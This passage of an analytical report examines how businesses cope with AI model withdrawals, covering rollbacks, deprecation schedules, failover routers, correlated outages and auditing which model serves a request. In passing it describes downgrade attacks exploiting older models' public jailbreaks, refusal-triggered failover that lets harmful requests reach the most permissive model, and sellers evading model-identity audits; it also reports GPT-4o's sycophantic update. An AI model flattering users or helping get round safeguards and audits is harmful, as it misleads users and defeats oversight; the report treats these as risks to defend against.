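Q_imt is the number of tokens of model m that host i served on day t, and P_imt is the host's price. The term γ_mt accounts for anything that affected the model everywhere that day, δ_im accounts for lasting differences between hosts, and ε_imt is the error. The estimate of β was −1.11 (standard error 0.22), so a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its tokens. Some of that loss would occur because OpenRouter's software automatically chooses a cheaper host.

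These customers are only moving between hosts of the same model, so this doesn't measure how easily they could leave the model itself, which a withdrawal can remove from every host. The customers who leave over a price rise are also the ones who find it easiest to leave, whereas a withdrawal forces out even those who find it hardest.

A rough calculation shows how badly the elasticity would serve as a measure of harm. Economists often measure what buyers lose when a product disappears by the area under the demand curve above the current price. If the elasticity had the same size, e, at every price, and customers currently spent R a day on the model, that daily loss would be

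∫ Q(x) dx, from the current price to infinity, = R/(e − 1), for e > 1

With e = 1.11, the loss is about nine times what customers spend. It falls to three times if e is one standard error higher, at 1.33, and becomes infinite if e is one standard error lower, at 0.89. The estimate depends almost entirely on what customers would do at prices that nobody has ever charged.

The diversion ratio is more useful. Fradkin describes it as a measure of how demand shifts when prices or availability change. If model A were withdrawn, the ratio would be the increase in use of model B divided by the lost use of model A. Launches give only indirect evidence about this ratio because they add a choice rather than remove one.

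Customers' responses to price changes also suggest where they would go if they lost a model. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, used data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products. When one product's price rose, use shifted about 15 times more strongly to products of the same type (open or closed) than to those of the other type. Someone losing a closed model would therefore probably look first at other closed models. The estimated response to a product's own price was −0.78, weaker than in the earlier study, but −1.10 under a different assumption about market size.

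All of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, an unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1% of all inference, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming.

### What companies report about themselves

Surveys of large companies seem to contradict the Azure data. Wang and colleagues, who work for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that 81% of the companies in their sample were testing or running at least three model families, up from 68% in a survey taken within the previous year. They acknowledge that their sample wasn't random and may favour companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Dataiku, which sells a platform for managing several models, reports a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers in which 81% expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026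 and 55% had already switched models at least once, mainly to save money.

In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, only 6% of US executives said they could lose their main AI vendor tomorrow without interruption. Another 20% said they would lose efficiency but keep their core functions, 47% expected at least one key function to stop working properly, and 27% said they relied on their vendors for most or all operations. Zapier sells software that connects applications to interchangeable AI models, so it benefits if customers worry about losing a vendor. Its article reports a sample of 500 executives, but its press release reports 542.

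These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Imagine a company that sends 93% of its tokens to GPT, 5% to Claude and 2% to Gemini, which one team is testing. The a16z survey would count it as using three model families, while a study like Demirer's would count it as heavily concentrated. If it lost GPT, its main applications would stop, as Zapier's respondents fear. Even a company that divides its spending evenly could have applications stop when it loses a model, if each application works with only one.

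Organisations often end up with several AI vendors by accident. A survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value found that the main reason for having several vendors was fragmentation within organisations, and that deliberately spreading risk came last. It also found that 81% of executives thought a seven-day outage at a main AI vendor would have a severe or critical impact.

Executives' estimates of how quickly they could switch deserve some scepticism. In Zapier's survey, 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. But of the two thirds who had already tried to move between AI platforms, 58% said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. In IBM's survey, 56% expected moving their core AI systems to take at least six months. The two surveys covered different things, but both suggest that executives should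 test their plans before relying on them.

Usage data from 2026 confirm that multihoming has spread. Datadog found that more than 70% of the organisations it monitors used three or more models. In data from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, 16% of businesses paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic in January, twice the share a year earlier. That works out at about 41% of those paying for either. The 41% had risen to 52% in Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), published in May. In Okta's sign-on records for June, most of its business customers used more than one AI platform, but Okta counts office software such as Microsoft 365 as a platform, which makes this easy to achieve.

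None of these sources reports how much of a firm's work goes to its main model, which Demirer and colleagues measured on Azure. The 2026 journal version of their paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data, so the finding that most multihoming firms put over 90% of their use on one model still dates from June 2025. That pattern may have changed considerably since.

Datadog's data show that firms often add models without removing old ones. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, almost two years after its release.

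## Going back to an older version

A firm that never removed its old models may already have a fallback running. An older version from the same developer usually needs the least adjustment, as it did for the many Fable 5 users who fell back on Opus 4.8, but it is an option only if someone can still run it.

### What a rollback needs

The developer needs the old version's weights and software that can still run them. This software spreads a model's calculations over many processors, and engineers tune it to a particular model and type of chip. If the developer has since changed its chips or rewritten the software, the old weights won't run until engineers adapt the software to them. The developer also needs hardware, which is probably running a newer model, and any separate filters that checked the old version's requests and replies. Customers need the instructions and settings that worked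 with the old version, which they may have overwritten when they upgraded.

The time all this takes depends mostly on whether the developer still serves the old version. These are rough estimates.

| State of the old version | Work remaining | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Still in service | Customers change the model's name; hosts add capacity | Minutes for one customer; hours to days for everyone |
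| Retired, weights stored | Find hardware, load the weights, get the software and filters working, test, reopen access | About a day if the model retired recently and everything else is still in place; weeks if the software or chips have changed |
| Deleted | Train again, if the data and code survive | Months, for a similar model rather than the same one |

Some evidence supports the shorter time estimates. Microsoft can switch an Azure customer's reserved capacity from one model to another in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the day after the government lifted its controls, but it had nearly three weeks to prepare. The estimate of weeks for a long-retired model is closer to a guess.

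### How much notice customers get

Developers and hosts publish rules for routine retirements, and these rules indicate how long an old version is likely to remain available. The table draws on OpenAI's deprecation page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's release notes, Google Cloud's account of model versions, Microsoft's lifecycle policy and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon Bedrock.

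| Service | Usual notice | Examples of retirement dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 14 January 2027. GPT-5.1: 1 April 2027 |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Sonnet 4.5: 30 November 2026. Opus 4.5: 22 January 2027. Fable 5: not before 9 June 2027 |
| Google's Gemini API | In 2026, anything from none to about 15 weeks | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1 June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1 December 2026. Gemini 4 Argon: 15 December 2026 |
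| Google Cloud | Sets a date once the next stable version is out; blocks new access a month before | Varies by model |
| Microsoft Azure | Sets a date at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminds customers at least 60 days before | GPT-5: 6 February 2027, on the June 2026 schedule |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most; 45 days for some | On each model's information card |

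OpenAI can retire a model faster when safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement with shortened notice. Their standard notice periods therefore don't protect anyone against an emergency withdrawal. The periods still help in an emergency because they keep the previous model available for a while after its successor arrives.

A model's retirement date also depends on the host. Microsoft's June schedule retired GPT-5 eight weeks later than OpenAI's does. By contrast, T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave 30 November 2026 as the last day for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on its AI service, although Anthropic will serve all three until at least June 2027. A customer planning a rollback should check its own host's dates.

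Cloud hosts restrict access to old versions before retiring them. On Bedrock, new customers can't start using a model once its notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Anyone keeping an old version there only for emergencies should therefore use it every week or so. Azure normally closes a model to new customers a year after launch. In a mass withdrawal, hosts would have to waive these rules before most displaced customers could use the older version.

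Unusually, Google's developer API often retires a model by redirecting requests for it to a newer one instead of returning an error. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model and will redirect Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

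Routing requests for Argon to Carbon keeps applications running, but it could mislead someone during an emergency. Suppose Google had to withdraw Carbon in January because of a dangerous flaw. A company searching its code for Carbon would miss every program that still named Argon, although those programs would have been using Carbon for weeks. To return to Argon, Google would also have to undo the routing, since changing the name in a request from Carbon to Argon would have no effect.

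### How many older versions are running

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic was serving 18 models and had already announced the retirement of two of them. Thirteen of the 18 were older than the newest model in their product line: five versions of Opus, three of Mythos, two each of Fable and Sonnet, and one of Haiku. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, so most customers had access to ten of these older versions.

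At least 15 older OpenAI text models were still running in early December. Fourteen of them, including small and specialised versions, are on OpenAI's list of models it plans to retire, and six of those close on 11 December. The other is GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI still recommends as a replacement for some retiring models even though GPT-6.1 Sol exists. The total may be higher, because the list covers only models that OpenAI plans to retire.

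Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed eight models older than Carbon that business customers could use in mid-November. They included Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash, which were no longer available through Google's developer API.

These counts are only partly reassuring. Withdrawing Fable 5.2 alone would leave two earlier versions of Fable, but withdrawing every Gemini 4 model would send developers back to the much smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash or a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts also don't show how many users each version could serve. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and an old version with few users probably has little hardware running it.

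### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to restore an old model later, but not necessarily quickly, because Anthropic did not promise to keep spare hardware or maintain the old serving software. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

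Neither OpenAI's deprecation page nor Google's release notes contains a similar promise. OpenAI sometimes sells a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which it can do only if it has kept the weights. Amazon likewise lets a customer and a developer make private arrangements after a model leaves Bedrock.

A model retired from one service often keeps running on another. Microsoft will keep GPT-4.1 in its cloud for US government customers until 14 October 2027, a year after the model's scheduled retirement from the commercial service. It plans to run customers' fine-tuned copies, which have extra training on the customer's own examples, until the same day. The hosts of a model like this already have its weights and working software and hardware, so restoring wider access would mostly depend on having enough capacity.

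### GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice gone back to an earlier model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version's replies were excessively flattering. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the process took about a day. This was an ideal case for a rollback because OpenAI had been running the previous version only days earlier and the update had caused the flaw.

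In the second reversal, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it after users objected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI could do this quickly because it was still serving GPT-4o through its API. In September it confirmed an extra safeguard, under which ChatGPT might move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen, including GPT-4o.

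OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then it accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Yet GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's data on business applications the following month. Most ChatGPT users had switched models when OpenAI changed the default, but in many of the business applications nobody had changed the model.

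Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of that version, and the latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. A customer who wanted GPT-4o as it behaved in late 2025 could therefore no longer get it, even though a model called GPT-4o remained available.

Wu studied what users felt they had lost by collecting 61,846 public posts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu then used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users wrote about how the model conversed and the relationship they had built with it over long use, and many found the replacement inadequate. People who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support it, so the posts show why some users objected but not how many did.

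*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked at reactions more broadly, comparing Reddit discussions before and after 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended an AI service that people used for companionship. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. Several of these increases were larger when users lost more of what sustained the relationship or got little help with the transition. For most of the changes, Do and colleagues required that users had visibly objected, so their averages probably overstate the distress an ordinary model replacement causes. The finding about help with the transition is still relevant to emergencies, when users would get very little.

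The August reversal gives some support to the embedding argument, because users' attachment to GPT-4o led OpenAI to restore it. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify a product rather than to stop a danger, so it lost little by bringing the model back. It also retired the model six months later despite the same campaign.

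### Why applications stay on old models

The programmers in Hua's study moved between Claude versions within days, but companies that have built a model into an application seem much slower to switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for open-weight models on the Chinese platform AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together still received 32% of requests for the most popular models, compared with about 25% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that customers may have stayed with the older models because they had already tested them and adapted their instructions to them. The study did not follow individual customers over time, so its data can't show how long a typical move takes.

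A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, explains why changing models was risky for one company. Its system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even a minor change in that output could put the whole system at risk. The company was only trying to move from the preview of a model to the finished version. Google allowed 18 days for this move on its developer API.

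The automation service Make warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still naming Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working. That kind of failure is obvious, but less obvious ones may do more damage. A new model can change the format of its replies or the way it uses tools without producing an error, and tests before launch may not catch this, according to a summary of Microsoft's advice by news.baeke.info (2026). In Microsoft's worked example, the customer ends up using both models for different work.

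Hosts sometimes switch customers to another model automatically. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft upgraded standard customers of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn such upgrades off, but then their application stops when the model retires. For agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gave customers 30 days to test Sonnet 4.6 before it replaced Sonnet 4.5. They could also delay the switch once by another 30 days, but an emergency would leave no time for testing or delay.

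Going back can break an application too, because newer models accept settings that older ones don't. Unlike earlier models, Google's Gemini 4 models let an application change its main instructions mid-conversation without reprocessing everything before the change. An application that relies on this feature would need new code to return to Gemini 3.8. Developers who moved from Gemini 2.5 to 3.8 had to replace the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering, so they would need to find the old values to go back.

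The API may also have changed. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. A customer who returned to Claude Opus 4.6 and needed the old temperature setting would also have to go back to an earlier version of the API. It takes little work to save the instructions, settings, API version and tool definitions together before each upgrade, and they are hard to reconstruct in a hurry.

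### How much ability a rollback costs

For some office work, going back to an older model sacrifices almost no performance. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, a July 2026 study, Fable 5 and the older Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 88% on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. Each model read a case and wrote one answer. An AI judge scored the answer by the share of items it satisfied on a checklist based on the instructor's solution.

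A stricter measure makes it less likely that the two models scored alike because the test was too easy for both. When an answer counted only if it satisfied every item on the checklist, Fable 5 passed 50.9% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.6%. Both could have scored much higher, and the difference was still within the margin of error.

The study also tested four generations of OpenAI models, which suggests how far back a customer could go. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, GPT-5 84.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.9%. Going back one generation lowers the score by 2.3 points, two by 6.5 and three by 23.3. On the stricter measure, GPT-4 Turbo passed 13.2% of the questions, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4. The previous generation would be a good substitute for this kind of work, but a model from two years earlier would not.

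The test is a limited guide to going back to an older version because the judge did not penalise false statements outside the checklist and no model had to carry out a long task. Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 on software engineering and producing office documents, even though Opus 4.8 is much more closely related to it than Sonnet 4.6 is.

An older model that performs about as well as a new one on short tasks could do much worse on long ones. In a simplified case where a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99 for the new model and 0.98 for the old one, they differ by one percentage point on a single step, but over 50 steps the new model finishes 61% of the time and the old one 36%. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, which changes these figures, but a model that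 is better at correcting itself will also have a larger advantage as tasks get longer.

A customer can expect to lose little when it rolls back a tool that drafts or analyses in one pass. But an agent that works unattended for hours may go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so the customer might do better to shorten its tasks or have people check its work partway through.

### Old weaknesses

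Restoring an older model also restores the problems its successor was meant to fix. According to Wu, OpenAI described GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so users who got GPT-4o back were using a model that OpenAI considered worse in this respect. An older version may also share the flaw that caused the newer one to be withdrawn.

Attackers have had longer to study an old model, and ways around its safeguards may already be public. Anthropic no longer updates models it classes as legacy, and an earlier version of its *Model deprecations* page warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones. Somebody who knew how to break an old model could have a reason to get the new one withdrawn. This is similar to a downgrade attack in computer security, in which the attacker makes a system fall back to an older and weaker form of protection.

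A developer can address some of these weaknesses by putting its newest filters in front of the older model, or by sending risky conversations to another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It would need to test the combination, because filters designed around one model's replies may miss problems in another's. If the filters fail, the older model's lower ability limits the damage from dangers that depend on skill, such as hacking, but not from flattery or emotional dependence.

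The old model's knowledge is also out of date. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so its training covers nothing from the two years since. An application is less affected if it supplies current documents with each request or lets the model search the web. One that relies on the model's memory may give last year's tax rules or recommend software with a recently discovered security hole, and its answers will be worded as confidently as before.

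## Switching to another developer's model

An older version doesn't help when all of a developer's models become unavailable at the same time. The customer then needs a model from another developer, usually one it knows less well. Software can make this switch within seconds, and some companies already rely on it during outages. A withdrawal is harder to handle, partly because software designed for outages is built on the assumption that the original model will soon be back.

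### How automatic failover works

Imagine a travel company whose router sends customers' questions to Claude, with GPT as the first substitute and Gemini as the second.

The router has to detect that Claude has failed. Most failed requests return an error code, such as 429 when the customer has sent too many requests or 404 when the thing requested doesn't exist. Waiting and retrying makes sense after a 429, but it won't bring back a withdrawn model. Codes can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 a fault made its coding agent, Codex, wrongly reject requests with a 429. A router following the usual rule for that code would have slowed down and kept trying OpenAI when it should have switched.

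The router should detect an outage by counting its own errors rather than wait for an official notice. When ChatGPT failed on 3 September, users' reports began 16 minutes before OpenAI's notice, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

Some failed requests return nothing, so the router also needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits. It is better to limit the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens than the total time, because a working model can spend minutes on a long answer.

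After a failure that may be temporary, the router pauses and tries again, doubling the pause each time. It also varies the pauses at random, because otherwise thousands of customers whose requests failed together would retry together. Retries have to be few because they add traffic to a service that is already failing. Three retries per request can raise traffic to as much as four times its normal level, or 16 times if the application and the router each make three. OpenAI found that retries added to its traffic during one failure of ChatGPT.

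Suppose the travel company's router waits 20 seconds for a reply and makes three attempts, with pauses of one and two seconds between them. A customer would wait 63 seconds before the router tried GPT. To spare later customers this wait, engineers use a circuit breaker, a rule that stops calls to a service after, say, half of the last 20 have failed. New questions then go straight to the next model on the list. If every model on the list fails, the application needs a simpler fallback, such as passing the question to a person.

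After a minute or so, the router sends Claude a few test requests, and if they succeed, it moves traffic back in stages. Moving everything back at once is risky because a service that has just recovered may fail again. In July 2026, OpenAI restored service by undoing a faulty update. A separate bug in its deployment system then led to a second disruption.

When a model is withdrawn, somebody has to turn off this automatic return. Otherwise, if a host restored the model before the customer was satisfied that it was safe, the router would start sending requests to it again without anyone's approval.

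Failover rules respond to errors, so they miss a model that returns bad answers without an error. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users would not have triggered any of the steps above. Switching models in the middle of a task can also make an agent repeat an action. If the travel company's agent books a flight and its next request to the model times out, the substitute may book the flight again. The company can prevent this by giving each booking a unique number that the airline's system will accept only once.

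### A second host or a second model

The easiest backup is the same model on another host, because the customer's instructions should work without changes and the replies should be much the same. It protects against failures limited to one place. On 19 July 2026, for example, maintenance reduced capacity in one of the regions that serve ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored service within an hour by sending traffic elsewhere.

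Four days later, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers removed network routes into and out of a region. OpenAI began shifting traffic away after about an hour, but the provider's automatic defences against attack then dropped traffic in other regions too, and full recovery took nearly seven hours. A customer choosing a second host should therefore check whether it depends on the same provider as the first.

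A second host doesn't help when a model is withdrawn, as Fable 5's customers found, so the customer needs a different model. Many businesses already pay more than one developer, but a subscription for office staff doesn't connect the second model to the company's applications.

A router's list of backups can include both the same model from another provider and a different developer's model, for example Claude from Anthropic, then Claude from Amazon, then GPT. The list should also record which entries are the same model, so that one command can remove every copy of Claude.

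### What doesn't carry over

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) warns that a failed handoff can expose gaps in logins, permissions, API compatibility and the transfer of context. Several of these gaps come from differences between developers.

One difference between developers is the format of tool calls. A model uses a tool by writing a structured request, which the application carries out. OpenAI's Chat Completions format puts the tool's inputs in a text string that the application has to decode, while Anthropic's format puts them in a structured object. The tool's results also go in different parts of the conversation. Routers can translate between such formats, but translating a job already under way is harder because the new model needs the whole history of calls. Some of the old model's reasoning may also be encrypted so that only its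 developer can read it.

Models also differ in context length, the maximum number of tokens they can take in at once. A substitute with a limit of 400,000 tokens will reject a conversation of 600,000. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so a document just under one model's limit may exceed another's even when the two limits are the same number. The application can summarise the conversation to make it fit, but the summary may leave out something the substitute needs.

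Refusals are trickier because they usually arrive as successful replies, so the router won't try another model unless the application checks for them. One model might refuse a pharmacist's question about lethal doses that another would answer. But if the router tries the next model after every refusal, a harmful request gets several chances, and the most permissive model on the list effectively sets the company's safety standard.

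A contract with one developer doesn't cover another's model. A law firm may have an agreement that stops Anthropic from storing its requests but only standard terms with OpenAI. Automatic failover would then send clients' confidential papers to a company that may keep them. A bank may have permission to process customers' records only within the European Union, while the substitute model runs only in the United States. The router can enforce such limits by keeping a separate list of permitted models for each type of data, though the lists for the most sensitive data may be very short. Lawyers can lengthen them by negotiating terms, but they are unlikely to manage this during an emergency.

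Ticong suggests a drill in which a company temporarily removes its main model and checks whether employees can finish the same task with the fallback. They should not have to request access, rebuild their instructions or wait for engineers. The company also has to test whether the fallback's answers are good enough, which takes longer.

### How often both services will be down

If two services fail independently and each is down a fraction q of the time, both are down at the same time for a fraction q². With q = 0.5%, that is 0.0025%, or about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for one service.

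Now suppose that a fraction β of each service's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Then

time both are down = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is downtime from shared causes, and the second is downtime from separate failures that happen to overlap. If β is 0.1, the total is 0.0005 + 0.0045², or about 0.052%. That is about 21 times what it would be if all failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

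| Arrangement, each service down 0.5% of the time | Time with no service | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 0.5% | 44 hours |
| Two, independent | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| Two, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 0.052% | 4.6 hours |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.050% | 4.4 hours |

Adding a third service that shares the same weakness cuts downtime by only about ten minutes a year. Reducing the fraction of failures that are shared, β, from a tenth to a hundredth cuts it by about four hours, so a customer would do better to find a second service that has few dependencies in common with the first. However, β is very hard for a customer to estimate.

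### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September in the United States, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within an hour and a half of each other. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below come mainly from the companies' notices, as reported by Ticong, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

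| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" |
| Gemini, from complaints and failed API requests | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | Google acknowledged no incident |

Ticong calculated that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes. Someone who switched to ChatGPT as soon as Claude failed could have worked for about 80 minutes before ChatGPT failed too.

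Going back to an older version wouldn't have helped much either. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Anthropic's list of affected models, which it called exhaustive, included Fable 5.1, Fable 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6, but not Sonnet or Haiku. Claude's smaller models may therefore have been better fallbacks that morning than its older large ones.

Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, probably from a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's largest customers, and a stock-market filing quoted by Willison shows that it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity across its two Colossus sites. Claude users got errors saying the service was overloaded,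 according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), as one would expect if Anthropic had suddenly lost a data centre.

The evidence is still circumstantial. Anthropic didn't name the infrastructure that failed, and Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, though it could have done so because Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers. The models may not have been in the same building, because *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that SpaceX had rented out the site after struggling to make it work for Grok.

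The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. It failed over an hour later, and IsDown recorded users getting 404 errors, which fit a routing error better than an overload. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory that people fleeing Claude and Grok had swamped ChatGPT. Overload can spread between developers this way, but nobody has shown that it did here. ITPro also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally.

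A 93-minute overlap between ChatGPT and Claude outages would rarely happen by chance, but it isn't rare enough to establish a common cause. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own figures for 90 days, in which ChatGPT was up 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 2.8 minutes in 90 days on average, so a 93-minute overlap would happen roughly once in eight years. But outages may well cluster in working hours, when traffic is heaviest and engineers are making changes. If they all fell in the busiest third of the week, such an overlap would happen about once in three years.

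The services may also be becoming less independent of one another. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November Google was renting computing power from SpaceX as well. Customers generally can't see which data centres run their models, so a company could pay three developers for protection and still depend on a single site.

### Counting days of disruption

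Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, examined 3.72 million reports from US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

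Growth may explain much of the apparent collapse in Claude's reliability. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and therefore the threshold for a disruption day. A disruption day takes only 301 reports for a service with a median of 30, but more than 20,000 for one with a median of 2,000. A growing service can therefore have more disruption days even if each user has no more trouble than before. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five largest spikes in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

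The reports come from people who noticed a problem and visited Downdetector, so they probably miss many failures inside business software. A disruption day may also contain an hour of trouble or a whole day. The totals don't show how often two services failed at the same time, which would be the most useful figure for planning a failover. However, Ookla points to large failures at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft's on 29 October, which AI users also noticed.

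### When the router fails

A router protects against the loss of a model but can itself fail. If the two services in the earlier calculation sit behind a router that is down 0.1% of the time, the total time without service rises from 0.052% to about 0.15%, and the router causes about two thirds of it. Running copies of the router in different places helps, as does keeping a direct connection to at least one model in case every copy fails.

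Routing mistakes are common enough to take seriously. On 14 July 2026, OpenAI changed how it directed web traffic and accidentally sent too much of it to too few servers, disrupting ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. The fault was in OpenAI's own systems, but a customer's router could fail in the same way.

Routers also attract attackers, because a router usually holds the customer's keys to every model and handles the text of every request. Attackers reportedly compromised LiteLLM, a widely used router package, in 2026. A malicious version could copy the keys, letting attackers run up bills or read stored data. The customer would then have to cancel the keys for all its models at once, including those held in reserve.

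### Checking which model replies

A customer that switches models through a router also has to trust the router to use the requested model. The router could send some or all requests to a cheaper model, by mistake or to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a way to detect such substitution, whether all requests or only some are redirected, using only the text of the replies.

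IRIS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing these, and their biases differ. One might choose 7 too often, while another avoids repeating a digit. The researchers train a classifier on replies from known models, then use it to judge how unusual each new reply would be for the advertised model.

Suppose that 5% of the real model's replies look suspicious, compared with 60% of the cheaper model's. If the router sends a fraction ε of requests to the cheaper model, the suspicious share will be

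0.05(1 − ε) + 0.60ε

An auditor who finds that 21.5% of replies look suspicious can work out that the cheaper model is answering 30% of requests. In tests with models from OpenRouter, IRIS detected substitution at this rate 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged a service that had not switched models 1.7% of the time. Those results cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues also compared hosts that claimed to run the same model, and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to low-level software and to quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. The audit doesn't show whether the differences affect the quality of ordinary work, but a customer that has tested a substitute on one host should repeat at least some of the tests before using another host.

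Outright fraud seems to be mainly a problem among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which about 46% of these resellers' endpoints, the addresses that accept requests, failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A mass withdrawal would make cheating more tempting, because the best substitutes would be scarce and customers would have little time to check what they were getting.

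A government could use the same kind of audit to look for a withdrawn model still on sale under another name. For comparison, it would need replies collected from the real model while that model was still running. A dishonest seller could try to recognise the test questions and answer them with a different model. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so passing an audit doesn't prove a model's identity.

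## Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

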